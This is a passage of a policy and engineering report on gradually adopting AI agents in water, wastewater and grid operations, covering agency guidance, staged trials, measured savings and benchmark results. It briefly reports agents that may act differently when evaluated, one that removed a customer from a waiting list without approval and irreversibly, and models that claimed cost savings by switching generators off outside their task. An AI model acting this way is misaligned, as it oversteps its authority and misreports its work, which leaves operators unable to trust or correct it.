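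This reply is enough to reject any demand that agents be flawless, but opponents have a good answer to it. When engineers assume that an operator will fail one time in ten, they can calculate how much additional protection the plant needs. They can't do this for an agent whose failure rate is unknown. Operators at different utilities also make different mistakes at different times, whereas 50 utilities using the same model could all fail in the same way on the same day. Learning from data would not fix bad specifications either, because someone still has to specify what the agent should do, and training conveys that only indirectly. A further 20% of the incidents in the HSE study came from changes after commissioning, which is worrying for software whose underlying model may change every few months.

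Ladkin describes NASA experiments from the early 2000s in which a neural network helped to fly a modified F-15 fighter. It adjusted a conventional controller's commands so that the pilot could steer normally even without some of the aircraft's control surfaces. Engineers checked such networks by simulating flight under very many randomly chosen conditions. These experiments are a counterexample to the claim that nobody can safely use a learned model for control. But the network had one narrow task, and a pilot was on board over a nearly empty desert, so the experiments are weak evidence that a language-model agent with many tools and an open-ended job would be safe.

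Khlaaf's remedy follows the same distinction. Developers would define the conditions in which an AI system is supposed to work, then assess its hazards within them, much as aviation regulators approve a particular aircraft design and not aircraft in general. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) finds that agents for power grids and other critical systems lack safety guarantees when conditions change, and that developers make little use of formal verification. It too proposes graded certification, like that in aviation, rather than excluding agents.

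## The case for gradual adoption under limits

Supporters of gradual adoption accept their opponents' main point, that nobody can yet estimate how often an AI agent would do something dangerous. But a utility that keeps agents away from its plant will never collect the evidence needed to make that estimate. Supporters would therefore have the utility start an agent on work where its mistakes do little harm, extend its authority as it proves reliable, and withdraw that authority when it doesn't. This approach works only if an agent's record at one stage predicts how it will behave with more authority, and if the utility remains able to return to an earlier stage.

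In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber agencies from five countries recommend this approach for AI agents in general. They advise organisations to increase an agent's access and independence in phases, and to keep evaluating the agent to decide whether to expand or reduce both. Until standards mature, the agencies want organisations to prioritise "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". Their advice mainly concerns language-model agents in office IT. They refer readers to the joint guidance of December 2025 for governing AI in operational technology (OT).

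### What an owner should settle first

CISA and its partners organise that guidance under four principles: understand AI, consider its use in OT, establish governance and assurance, and embed oversight and failsafe practices. The advice is voluntary. Contributors included BP, several Australian infrastructure organisations, and companies that sell cybersecurity products, such as Darktrace and Palo Alto Networks.

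Under the first principle, the agencies list ten risks. Attackers can manipulate a model or its data. The training data may be poor, and a model can "drift", becoming less accurate as the plant changes, for example after a town replaces a pump. AI decisions are hard to explain, which makes faults slower to find, and owners may struggle to produce the records that regulators require. False alarms distract operators and can cause needless shutdowns. Staff may come to depend on the AI. It may not work with older equipment, it makes the system more complex, and it may be too unreliable for critical decisions. The agencies do not estimate how likely or costly any of these risks is, so a utility can use the list to decide what to investigate but not whether to go ahead.

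The second principle covers the business case and the vendor. In a fictional example, an owner considers AI that would predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The owner sets targets in advance, including 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, and requires false alarms to be rare. Setting targets first makes it harder to declare success regardless of the results. But the only risk named in the example is that staff replace equipment too early, and an agent that controls pumps could do much more harm than that.

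Owners should ask vendors where a product contains AI, where the model runs, and whether it works without a constant internet connection. The contract should let the owner switch AI features off. Vendors should disclose any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action.

Under the third principle, owners should test first on equipment built for testing, then on more realistic systems that include real hardware, and only then in the working plant. The agencies acknowledge that current international AI standards are designed mainly for IT. A utility therefore has to write much of its own test.

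The fourth principle covers AI in operation. Staff can handle an advisory system's recommendations through their existing procedure for approving changes. The agencies urge more caution with AI that influences control directly, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. They advise owners to set safety thresholds at which a person steps in, to log the AI's actions under its own identity, and to decide in advance when the plant will return to conventional automation or manual operation.

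They also prefer designs in which the OT network sends data out to the AI without giving the AI standing access back in. That works for forecasts and advice, but an agent that sets targets needs some route into the network, so a utility that moves from advice to control gives up part of this protection.

### Language models and safety decisions

The guidance's warning, quoted in part in the previous section, is that "AI such as LLMs" (large language models) "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions. In the same entry of their risk table, the agencies write that AI in general "may not be reliable enough to independently make critical decisions" in industrial settings.

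The words "such as" extend the warning beyond language models, and "almost certainly" makes it weaker than a ban. Throughout the guidance, "safety" means physical safety, not cybersecurity, but the agencies do not define a "safety decision". At a waterworks, the term could be read broadly or narrowly. It clearly includes deciding when to shut off a chlorine pump. Waiting until 2 a.m. to fill a tank because electricity is cheaper then looks like a cost decision, but it could leave the town short of water for a fire at midnight. A utility could resolve the ambiguity by having engineers set the minimum tank level and letting the agent choose only among levels above it.

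The six agencies' advice on agents is stricter, limiting their use to "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Read literally, this would bar a language-model agent from ever setting targets for a town's water supply, however well it had performed as an adviser. But the agencies also tell organisations to classify an agent's actions by their impact, likelihood and reversibility. A utility might argue that tight limits make the task low-risk, but it would have to show that the limits work.

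### Keeping a way back

*Load-Bearing*, a 2026 paper by Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, argues that resilience must be built now, before reversing course becomes too difficult and expensive. As AI replaces workers, they expect people to have fewer chances to intervene. AI and infrastructure also depend on each other, because data centres need electricity and water. A blackout could therefore disable a remotely hosted agent just when operators wanted its help to restore power.

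The authors compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. The proposed remedies are meant for federal and state governments and businesses, and are based on established practice for bringing new technology into critical systems. The authors believe current investment in AI is large enough to pay for making it resilient, but that this opportunity will not last.

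The comparison is a good argument for deciding on limits before installing agents. It is less clear how much time is left to do so. Pendleton and colleagues describe AI as becoming essential to managing the grid, but most grid operators in the IEA's survey did not yet use it in real-time operations, so they could probably still manage without it.

Going back also requires that the agent's actions be reversible. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an agent that fulfilled a user's request by removing another customer from a waiting list, which the user had not approved and the agent could not reverse. At a waterworks, staff can refill a low tank within hours, but they cannot recall contaminated water that people have already drunk. An agent should therefore control tank levels long before anyone considers letting it control chemical doses.

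### Knowing what the equipment did

A utility can't judge an agent without a record of what happened in its OT network. Robert M. Lee (2026) argues in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* that many organisations lack this record because they monitor only their office network or invest too little in OT monitoring to find the cause of an incident. Lee heads Dragos, which sells OT monitoring, so he has a commercial interest in this argument.

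The argument for gradual adoption is still sound, but it depends on good records. Suppose a town's water tank drains overnight. The cause could be a burst pipe, a stuck valve, a false sensor reading, an intruder or the AI agent. Without a record of the commands and readings, staff cannot tell whether to repair the pipe or withdraw the agent, and they have no basis for giving the agent more authority later.

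Lee's figures are less persuasive. In Dragos's data, industrial organisations with comprehensive OT monitoring detected and contained ransomware in an average of five days, compared with 42 days across the industry. Organisations that monitor well probably do other things well too, so monitoring may explain only part of the difference. The figures also concern ransomware, not faulty AI.

Lee also warns that an AI product could disappear overnight if the market collapses. He wants utilities to get continuity commitments from vendors, document where they depend on AI, and remain able to operate without it. The OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, similarly calls for US policy on AI security to make operational resilience a central aim. Its paper *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants. The paper's 18 recommendations include stronger basic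 cybersecurity, but also more use of AI to defend OT.

### A town's water pumps, stage by stage

An invented example shows what gradual adoption could involve. A town's programmable logic controller (PLC) starts a pump when the water tank falls to 60% full and stops it at 90%. The town wants an agent to pump more when electricity is cheap. Engineers have decided that the tank must never fall below 50%, so that there is enough water to fight fires.

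| Stage | What the agent does | Evidence needed to move up | Condition for moving back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Offline test | Schedules pumps in a simulator, using past demand and invented emergencies | Pressure and tank levels are as safe as under the existing rules in every scenario, and costs are lower than with a conventional optimiser | The agent fails a scenario: engineers redesign it or stop |
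| 2. Running alongside | Reads live data and records schedules that nobody carries out | A year of schedules within all limits, with complete logs | A schedule breaks a limit, or the demand forecasts drift |
| 3. Advice | Proposes each day's schedule, which an operator enters, changes or rejects | Electricity bills fall, and operators catch bad schedules and can still plan without the agent | Operators miss a bad schedule, or savings disappear |
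| 4. Bounded targets | Moves the PLC's start mark between 55% and 75%, while the PLC runs the pump | A safe season under these limits, before any widening of the range | Pressure or tank level crosses a warning threshold, data stop arriving, or staff suspect an intrusion: the PLC returns to 60% and 90% |

If the underlying model changed, the agent would return to the offline test from whatever stage it had reached. The procedure does not include direct control, since the tank gives the PLC plenty of time to carry out a target.

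The offline test needs more than one measure of success. *Gym4ReaL* (2025), a set of simulated tasks for learned controllers, includes a town's water network and compares a learned pump controller with the network's default tank-level rules. It measures both how much demand the controller meets and the risk of overflow.

Wen, Tang and colleagues' *WaterAdmin* (2026) shows how a single measure could mislead. They consider language models unsuitable for controlling pumps directly, because the models are slow and may choose physically impossible actions. Their language model instead predicts demand from descriptions of local events, and a separate learned controller sets the pumps and valves. In a simulated network, the best version used 0.85 megawatt-hours per hour, compared with 30 under the existing rules. But its violation rate for the minimum pressure limit was 15%, compared with 3% under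 the rules. It would easily pass the offline test if only energy were measured, but would fail on pressure.

The energy saving is also less impressive than it looks. The existing rules exceeded the maximum pressure limit 93% of the time, so almost any sensible controller would have used less energy. The learned controller without the language model used 2.96 megawatt-hours, achieving about 93% of the saving. The table therefore requires a comparison with a conventional optimiser as well as with the current rules.

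An agent can be tested on real data without endangering anyone by running it alongside the existing system but giving it no control. Comparing the two is imperfect, however, because the agent's choices don't affect the conditions it faces later. If the agent would have filled a water tank overnight and the existing rules did not, by noon it is planning for an emptier tank than it would have had. Engineers have to simulate what would have followed from its earlier choices.

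A clean record is also limited evidence of safety. By the formula in the previous section, a year without a dangerous schedule shows with 95% confidence only that such schedules would occur less than about three times a year. The six agencies also warn that language-model agents may behave differently when someone is evaluating them. Although a trial can reveal a bad agent, it therefore cannot show that an agent is safe enough to run without limits. At the fourth stage, safety has to come mainly from the PLC's permitted range and from separate protective systems, whose weaknesses a later section examines.

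Engineers can also limit the agent's overall risk. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Augmented Online Control for Decarbonizing Water Infrastructures*, propose a rule that applies at every step:

Learned controller's total risk so far ≤ (1 + λ) × trusted controller's total risk so far

The risk score rises as the water level moves away from its normal value and as the pumps draw more power. The utility chooses λ in advance. A λ of 0.2 allows the learned controller 20% more risk than the trusted one would have run, and a larger λ gives it more freedom to save energy. Yang and colleagues prove that averaging the two controllers' commands cannot guarantee this limit unless the learned controller's commands get no weight. Their method restricts each action to a set that keeps total risk within the limit. In experiments on a building's water supply, it cut energy costs and emissions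 while respecting the limit.

However, the rule limits total risk, not the risk in any one hour. If the trusted controller takes one unit of risk an hour for a day and λ is 0.2, the day's limit is 28.8 units. A learned controller that had used 23 units after 23 hours could then take 5.8 in the last hour, almost six times the usual amount, so the town would still need a fixed minimum tank level.

### Pressure to pass every stage

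Staged adoption can become a formality. Lee reports that boards, executives and investors are pushing for AI, which puts pressure on testing time and reduces scrutiny of new vendors. In Dragos' *Preparing Critical Infrastructure for the AI Revolution* (2026), he adds that companies would adopt these products more slowly if they were called anything other than "AI". He also sees poor understanding between the teams managing risk and those managing adoption. Lee gives no figures on how often companies cut tests short, but a manager who has promised savings has an incentive to do so, because delaying an agent brings an immediate loss, while the accident that the delay might prevent may never happen.

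Gradual adoption is harder to reverse in its later stages. By then the town has paid for the agent and may have reassigned the people who used to schedule the pumps. Reversing course would mean bringing them back and admitting a mistake. Because each extension of the agent's authority may look small, the town could come to depend on it fully without ever deciding to.

A utility can make this less likely. It can set the pass marks before the trial begins and have someone whose budget does not depend on the savings decide whether the agent has met them. It can make the return to fixed rules automatic, so that nobody has to argue for it during an incident. It can also run the pumps without the agent for one week every month, which keeps staff in practice and shows whether the savings are real. The agencies' advice is voluntary, however, so a utility that wants to hurry can skip these steps.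 A later section considers whether the law should require them.

If a utility cannot credibly commit to returning to its old method, opponents of agents have the better argument. That utility should use agents only for advice, because the old method is easiest to return to at that stage.

### What caution costs

The opposite objection is that stages waste time. The pump procedure would take at least two years, and language models change within months, so a utility would either finish with an outdated model or keep updating and never finish. The sensible compromise is to automate the offline test, so that the utility can run it on a new model within days, and to shorten the later stages when the permitted range stays the same. Some risk remains because a new model may fail in ways that the old tests do not cover.

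For water, waiting would forgo only modest savings. Yang and colleagues estimate that US water infrastructure spends about $4 billion a year on energy. If agents cut this by a tenth at every utility, which is a generous assumption, they would save $400 million a year, or a little over one dollar per US resident. The town would also get much of its share of the savings at the advice stage, since an operator can enter a day's pumping schedule in a few minutes.

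Delay could do more harm on power grids. Where an agent directs thousands of batteries, the advice stage could cover only a sample of them, or one instruction for the whole group. A utility might then move to bounded targets sooner, starting with a few batteries whose failure the grid could easily absorb.

Emergencies are the hardest case for gradual adoption, because an agent's good record on ordinary days is weak evidence of how it will perform in a rare storm. Most of the evidence would have to come from simulations and exercises. Until it does, an agent trusted with limited control on ordinary days should go back to only advising operators when conditions fall outside those staff have tested it in, even though this sacrifices some of the speed that makes it attractive.

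## How large the efficiency gains have been

All three positions depend partly on how much AI saves when utilities use it. The best measured result comes from French wastewater plants, where AI that set targets for the air supply cut electricity use by about 5% while it was running. In grid control rooms, AI assistants have sped up some tasks, but their developers have published little evidence of how much time or money they save.

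### Assistants in grid control rooms

CAISO, the Californian grid operator, uses its outage agents every day, but only for advice. Latitude Media reported that the supplier, OATI, spent several months interviewing more than 200 staff, and that by July 2025 grid operators were testing four agents one at a time. According to Khuhro, the agents were in production a year later.

The number of hours this deployment saves is unknown, because Khuhro gives no figure for review time with the agents' help. The best-known figures are 40 hours of analysts' work a day and under eight minutes for the agents' nightly checks. They do not amount to a saving of 40 hours, because analysts still review the requests the next day, using the agents' report. CAISO chose total review time as its first measure of success, and got a baseline by timing a single review and scaling up.

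Khuhro also reports that looking up a procedure or a wiring diagram now takes seconds instead of minutes. An analyst who made 20 three-minute searches a day would save about an hour. Staff also have a new map of spare generating capacity across the region, which may be worth more than the time saved but is harder to value. GovTech reported that CAISO would set the criteria for judging the pilot, but the published results come from the supplier, in Khuhro's summary of a CAISO talk.

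Two other assistants are at an earlier stage. EPRI (2026), a research institute for the power industry, has built an advisory tool called aLLarMa that answers plain-English questions about grid alarms. An operator can ask which alarms concern voltage, or which keep switching on and off, and receive a table with an explanation. This year EPRI added basic suggestions for action. It keeps the language model separate from the operational data. The public demonstration covers a single substation. EPRI expects the tool to speed up decisions but gives no measurements.

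eGridGPT, a national laboratory's AI assistant for grid operators, now has an alarm dashboard that runs on local computers. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) gives no measured savings for eGridGPT. It does list obstacles to wider use, including confidentiality agreements that keep grid data from developers and the risk that a model may never have trained on extreme events. Eurelectric's *Enline* (2026) lists large gains for another advisory agent, but outsiders cannot check them because it gives no baseline and names no utility that achieved them.

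### A trial at 164 wastewater plants

Wastewater plants use bacteria to break down organic pollution. Blowers supply the bacteria with oxygen, a step called aeration that typically uses more than half of a plant's electricity. Conventional controls react to current sensor readings, for example by keeping the oxygen level above a threshold that engineers choose when the plant opens and rarely change.

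Veolia, a French water-system operator, has installed AI from the start-up PureControl at many of its plants. Machine-learning models predict how much water and pollution will arrive, using sensor readings, laboratory samples and the weather forecast. The system calculates when and how hard to run the blowers, given electricity prices, and sends set points to the plant's existing automation. It is a supervisory control system and does not use a language model.

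Abitbol, Aghion and colleagues (2026), in *Green AI in Industry*, measured the effect at 164 plants with data from January 2022 to July 2025. By the end, 139 of the plants had the AI. Plants adopted it at different times, so the researchers could compare each one with others that were still waiting:

Effect of AI = change at a plant after it switches the AI on − average change at waiting plants over the same weeks

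Suppose electricity use falls by 8% at a plant that switches on its AI in spring, and by 3% at plants that have not switched theirs on yet. The weather or the season probably explains the 3%, so the AI accounts for about 5 percentage points of the drop. This comparison is much more reliable than comparing one plant's bills before and after.

The results below are averages over the first ten weeks, and cover the whole plant.

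| Reduction in | AI running all the time | AI installed, whether or not it is running |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | 5.4% | 3.0% |
| Carbon emissions from electricity | 6.0% | 3.3% |
| Electricity cost | 8.2% | 4.6% |

The 5.4% figure has a 95% confidence interval of 2.1% to 8.7%. The right-hand column is more relevant to a utility deciding whether to buy the system, because the AI was off 42% of the time after installation. Of the hours that the researchers classed as interruptions, 46% occurred because plant managers had withdrawn permission, 24% because PureControl's own staff had taken over, and 30% because the connection had failed.

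People may switch the AI off when a plant is in difficulty, which could distort the comparison. After removing weeks with many deliberate interruptions, Abitbol and colleagues still found a 4.4% saving with the AI running all the time. They also checked whether plants were less efficient with the AI off than before it was installed, perhaps because staff had stopped paying attention. The plants used 2.8% more electricity in those periods, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after accounting for deliberate interruptions.

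Ammonium and nitrate in the treated water both fell, and the odds of meeting the legal limit for ammonium rose by 79%, so the savings did not come from treating the water less. The AI also helped on days with extremely heavy rain. It used more electricity while the rain fell but returned to normal sooner, which offset nearly all the extra consumption that such days caused at other times. But rain that heavy fell on only about one day in a thousand, so this finding rests on few cases.

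An average plant that ran the AI all the time would save €199 a week, or about €10,400 a year. The system costs about €2,800 a year. At the lower percentage in the right-hand column, the plant would save about €5,800 a year, or about €3,000 after paying for the system. The servers that run the AI use less than 1% of the electricity it saves.

Outside economists did the analysis with European Union funding, but they were not fully independent of the companies. The Veolia Institute (2026) describes the study as a partnership with Veolia and PureControl, and PureControl supplied most of the data. The plants had volunteered, and only two of them were small because Veolia did not expect the system to pay for itself at that size. Ten weeks is too short to show whether the savings last for years.

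### Why better forecasts save air

A plant that supplies too little air may break its discharge limits, while one that supplies too much only wastes electricity. Operators therefore add a safety margin. Abitbol and colleagues describe the best margin with a formula, in which every cost is per unit of air:

Share of possible needs to cover = (cost of too little air − electricity price) ÷ (cost of too little air + cost of too much air)

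In an invented example, each unit of air a plant falls short costs 10, each excess unit costs 1, and the electricity to supply a unit costs 1. The plant should then supply enough air for 9/11, or 82%, of the situations it might face. If the need follows a bell curve with an average of 100 units and a standard deviation of 20, that means supplying 118 units. A forecast that halved the standard deviation would let the plant supply 109 units, about 8% less, with the same risk of falling short.

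The French results fit this explanation. Savings were largest, at about 13%, when very little wastewater was arriving, because fixed rules waste the most air then. Consumption fell by 7.4% in the hours when electricity was expensive and did not change significantly, in the statistical sense, when it was cheap. This is why plants' costs fell by more than their electricity use.

### Why slower pumps save power

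Pumping offers a different kind of saving. Where most of a pump's work goes into overcoming friction in the pipes, its power varies roughly with the cube of its speed:

New power ÷ old power = (new speed ÷ old speed)³

A pump running 10% slower therefore needs about 27% less power (0.9³ ≈ 0.73). But it moves about 10% less water and has to run longer to deliver the same amount, so the energy used per cubic metre falls by about 19%.

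Reducing a pump's flow saves much less energy per cubic metre when most of the energy goes into lifting water rather than overcoming friction. Suppose a pump raises water 30 metres and friction adds the equivalent of another 10 metres. Reducing the flow by 10% cuts the friction to 8.1 metres but leaves the 30 metres unchanged. The total falls from 40 to 38.1 metres, so each cubic metre takes only about 5% less energy if the pump's efficiency stays the same. The same AI could therefore produce very different savings in a hilly town and a flat one.

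Running pumps slower requires a variable-speed motor and enough storage, but not necessarily AI. *Data-driven Predictive Energy Optimization in a Wastewater Pumping Station* (2019) describes an earlier controller with hand-written rules. On rainy days its pumps sped up quickly to prevent flooding, and on dry days they responded more gently. The paper instead varies the target level of the tank. Keeping the tank fuller can save energy because the pump doesn't have to lift water as far, but it leaves less room for a sudden storm.

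The evidence for AI control of drinking-water pumps is weaker than the French evidence on aeration. The pump savings described in the previous section came from a simulated network and experiments on one building's supply, not from a comparison of many working plants.

### What the percentages refer to

PureControl's *From innovation to standard* (2026) reports that Veolia's plants cut their energy costs by 18%, more than twice the 8.2% in the study. The two figures are compatible because PureControl counts only the energy used for aeration. If aeration uses half of a plant's electricity, an 8.2% saving on the whole bill is about 16% of the aeration cost. But plants saved 4.6% on average after installation, which is only about 9% of the aeration cost.

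Electricity is also only part of what a plant costs to run. Consider a plant that cuts the energy used for aeration by 20%, where aeration uses half of the electricity and electricity is 30% of operating cost:

20% × 50% × 30% = 3% of operating cost

These proportions vary widely. *Nitrification kinetics, N2O emission, and energy use in intermittently aerated hybrid reactor* cites figures of 25–60% for energy's share of operating costs and 50–75% for aeration's share of energy use. The same 20% saving could therefore be worth 2.5% to 9% of operating cost. Where electricity is 30% of operating cost, the French system would reduce total operating cost by 2.5% with the AI always on, and by 1.4% at the level of use plants achieved in practice.

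Some published figures are inconsistent. Xylem (2025), a water technology company, reports that its software cut aeration energy at the main sewage plant in Trier, Germany, by more than 20%, which it equates with 4,000 kilowatt-hours a year, or the consumption of about 50 four-person households. That is 80 kilowatt-hours per household, too little to run a refrigerator for a year. If 4,000 kilowatt-hours were more than 20% of the plant's aeration energy, aeration for a whole city would have used less than 20,000 kilowatt-hours a year, while the average plant in the French study used nearly 590,000 in total. At least one of Xylem's numbers must be wrong, but a reader cannot tell which.

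### Old practice is an easy baseline

The French study compared AI with automation with fixed thresholds. For two or three months before a plant switched on the AI, PureControl's staff set those thresholds while the models trained. The baseline may therefore have included some retuning, although the plants ran much as before. The study did not test the AI against a modern conventional controller with its own forecasts. Such a controller might have achieved part of the 5.4%.

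One of the study's findings supports this suspicion. Abitbol and colleagues grouped plants by how much electricity they had used per unit of wastewater before they started using the AI. The most efficient fifth showed no significant saving, while the other four groups saved similar percentages, so a utility that already runs its plants well may have little to gain.

A Spanish plant shows how much engineers can save without machine learning. Lozano Avilés, Del Cerro Velázquez and Lloréns Pascual del Riquelme (2020), in *Methodology for Energy Optimization in Wastewater Treatment Plants. Phase III*, describe three rounds of improvements at San Pedro del Pinatar, a plant that used 1.03 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre of wastewater at the start:

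| Change | Energy use afterwards (kWh per cubic metre) |
|---|---|
| Adjusting the concentration of solids so that the bacteria need less oxygen | 0.83 |
| Redesigning the air supply | 0.67 |
| Adding sensors, valves and a predictive control system | 0.61 |

Energy use fell by 41% in total, and about six-sevenths of that drop came before the new control system. That system combined mathematical models with fuzzy logic, a way of writing rules that allow for "slightly high" as well as "high", and sent set points through the existing PLC and SCADA. Together with the new equipment, it cut energy use by a further 9%.

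This does not prove that conventional control beats AI. The Spanish plant had been unusually wasteful, partly because it received much less wastewater than it was designed for. The study also had no comparison plants, so changes in weather or flow may explain some of the improvement. Still, a utility that buys AI before fixing its air supply could miss a much larger saving than the AI provides.

Evidence is also missing for membrane bioreactors, which filter wastewater through fine membranes and use about twice as much energy as conventional plants. *Wastewater Membrane Bioreactors* (Al-Rashed, 2026) reviewed research up to the end of 2025 and found no peer-reviewed measurement of energy saved by machine-learning control at a full-scale membrane bioreactor. The best comparable result was a 20% cut in aeration energy from a conventional feedback controller guided by a model of the bacteria.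 Al-Rashed warns that people sometimes credit such savings to machine learning.

### Data centres and a chemical plant

Learned control has been used for longer outside public utilities. In 2016, Google announced that recommendations from its AI had cut the energy used to cool its data centres by up to 40%. Operators found carrying out the recommendations by hand too much work, so by 2018 the company had let the AI act by itself. Every five minutes the AI chose new settings, which the local control system checked before applying. Based on its own measurements, Google reported that savings grew from about 12% to 30% over nine months.

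Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind later tested a similar controller at two commercial sites with Trane, which makes cooling equipment. They reported savings of about 9% and 13% in 2022, compared with the sites' existing controllers. The results are not directly comparable with those from the data centres, but they suggest the early figures were a poor guide to what other owners could expect.

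The chemical plant provides better evidence for direct control. In early 2022, a learned controller from the Japanese company Yokogawa operated valves on a distillation column for 35 days at a plant owned by JSR. Conventional controllers had not coped with this task, so experienced staff had been adjusting the valves by hand. The plant's next owner, ENEOS Materials, formally adopted the controller in 2023 after about a year of use. The two companies reported that it used 40% less steam than manual control, which was the realistic baseline here. However, the companies measured the result themselves, and only on one column.

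### How much of the gain needs an agent

The French system makes a forecast, chooses set points and sends them to the plant. An advisory tool could do the first two steps and leave the third to a person, but that would probably cost more than it saved. The average plant saves less than €30 a day even with the AI always on, which would pay for very little of an engineer's time. If set points changed every 15 minutes, someone would have to approve 96 a day at each plant, each worth only about 30 cents. Google's operators had the same difficulty with far larger savings at stake.

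This supports supervisory control, but not direct control. The plant's existing automation carried out the French set points, and the study gives no reason to think that direct AI control of the blowers would have saved more. The savings did not require a language model, and some may not even require a learned controller. Roughly a third of the French cost saving came from shifting aeration into cheaper hours. The conventional system in Spain did this too, and most of the French plants had only two electricity prices a day to schedule around.

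At CAISO, by contrast, outage requests contain free-form notes, and operators search hundreds of documents for the procedure that applies. Language models are good at this kind of reading, which fixed rules and optimisers handle badly, so some of the time saved probably depends on using language models. But the agents can save that time without having any authority over equipment.

A utility could test AI at its own plant by rotating weekly between its existing rules, a well-tuned conventional controller and the AI. With enough weeks in each season, the difference in results between the conventional controller and the AI would show how much the AI adds. The trial should count the weeks in which staff switched the AI off, as well as the cost of maintaining each system.

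## How reliably AI agents carry out operating tasks

An agent's savings matter little if it often gets the job wrong. In recent simulations, the best language-model agents carried out short, precisely worded grid studies almost without error. They did worse when they had to decide for themselves what to look for, and simple conventional rules sometimes worked better than the agents. Much less evidence comes from working grids and waterworks.

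### From a request to an answer

Suppose an engineer asks which line failure would do the most harm to a grid. GridMind, the advisory agent from Argonne National Laboratory, would handle the request roughly as follows:

1. The language model works out what the engineer wants and which grid the question concerns.
2. It chooses a program and fills in the inputs, such as the line to remove.
3. The program, here a power-flow solver, calculates the flow on every line and the voltage at every bus (a point where lines, generators or customers connect).
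4. Automatic checks test whether the solver reached a solution, whether generation matches demand, and whether any limit is broken.
5. The language model interprets the results, then runs another simulation or writes an answer.

GridMind also logs each change to the simulated grid, so that a follow-up question starts from the right version.

AI agents perform much better when they leave the arithmetic to a solver. Rojas and colleagues had a language model schedule electric-car charging with and without one. The model found the optimal schedule with the solver, but left 7.5 to 9.5 times as much of the cars' demand unmet without it.

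Other agents also propose actions. *Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one agent plans how to clear overloads and voltage problems by operating switches, using batteries or cutting some customers' demand. A second agent tries the plan on a simulated copy of the grid. A third checks whether the problems are gone and whether new ones have appeared. If the plan hasn't improved things, the system undoes it and starts again.

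### Where errors enter

An agent can give a wrong answer even when the solver works correctly, for example by doing a different task from the one it was given. In *Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning*, Konjicija and Peleš (2026) asked four models to cut costs on a simulated 200-bus grid by adjusting generators' output. The outputs were already the cheapest possible, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 correctly reported no improvement. GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro reported savings of 37% and 35%, but they had switched whole generators off instead of only adjusting their output. These savings looked excellent because the simulated grid had a lot of spare generation running, but on a real grid the operator may have been keeping those generators in reserve.

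Agents also lack context that engineers take for granted. Konjicija and Peleš asked the same models to find the most critical single-line failures, ranked by "cost increase, voltage violation, or infeasibility". A failure is infeasible if the solver can find no workable way to run the grid, which may mean a blackout. An engineer would look for those cases first, but the agents prioritized cost, apparently because it came first in the list. All four models missed one infeasible failure, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed a second. The grid has only 246 lines and transformers, so a conventional program that tried each in turn would have found both.

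A tool call can fail because the agent gives a program unusable inputs. *PowerBench* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 300 questions about the synthetic records of 761 pieces of grid equipment. On questions that required applying a maintenance rule, Qwen3.8-Max located 91% of the sources it needed. But 81% of its tool calls failed, so it retrieved only 41% of the evidence.

Misread results are harder to catch. In *AgentiGrid* (Tsybina, Brunhoeber and colleagues, 2026), agents added a large load to one bus, and its voltage fell by 16% of the normal level. In two sessions, GLM-5.3 used another bus's earlier voltage by mistake and reported a fall of less than 3%. A check that every number came from the solver would have missed the error, because each number was correct for some bus.

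Engineers may miss a problem even when an agent flags it. In a sample run that Argonne published, GridMind reported 4,242 MW of demand and only 3,868 MW of generation, which is impossible on a working grid. It flagged the gap and suggested that the two figures might be on different scales, but still rated the solution's convergence as good. An engineer who read only the headline result could have missed the discrepancy.

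Poor data adds to these errors. *FLARE* (Subrahmanyam and Choudhary, 2026) tested how well five small models restored power after faults on simulated distribution networks. The best, Qwen 2.5-7B, did 40–50% worse on the main score when it had fewer sensor readings and some reports were wrong. One setting labelled readings as 45 minutes old but did not supply old readings, so the effect of stale data remains largely untested. An agent that relied on old readings could reconnect a line that had since failed.

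Finally, an agent may face a situation unlike anything in its training. Al-Refai and colleagues recommend switching to a safe fallback when that happens. Such situations are hard to detect because the agent may still produce an ordinary-looking answer when the combination of readings is new to it.

### Short studies and open-ended searches

Agents do best when the request specifies nearly everything. Tsybina and colleagues tested GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3 on a task the researchers call "relatively simple". They gave the models exact instructions, including where and when to simulate a short circuit on a 10,000-bus grid. In all 120 sessions, the agents issued the right commands and matched the results a person had obtained with the same software.

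*Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) tests AI agents on 41 short problems, such as calculating a fault current or scheduling a small grid's generators. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex program, met every hard constraint on 40 of the published problems and on all 41 new variants. Cheaper models did much worse, and one reported a fault current a thousand times too small. Scores also depended on the software around the model. GLM-4.6 averaged 0.78 out of 1 in one agent program and 0.44 in another, so a utility has to test the whole system it plans to install, not just the model.

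GridMind's results are good, but they are limited evidence of reliability. It solved a standard 118-bus scheduling problem every time with each of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet. Argonne's researchers also asked it for the five most critical lines, but they had no reference answer to check the results against. Five models gave the same list, with a worst overload of 137%, while GPT-5 Mini gave a different list, with a worst overload of 165%. Agreement among models is weak evidence that they are correct, since the four models Konjicija and Peleš tested all missed the same dangerous failure.

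In tests of Grid-Agent, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash cleared every violation. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite succeeded in 63% of cases and GPT-4.1 nano in 44%. The researchers have not yet compared the system with a conventional optimiser, so the results do not show that a utility needs an agent to clear violations. Developers have since released stronger models than any used in the GridMind and Grid-Agent tests.

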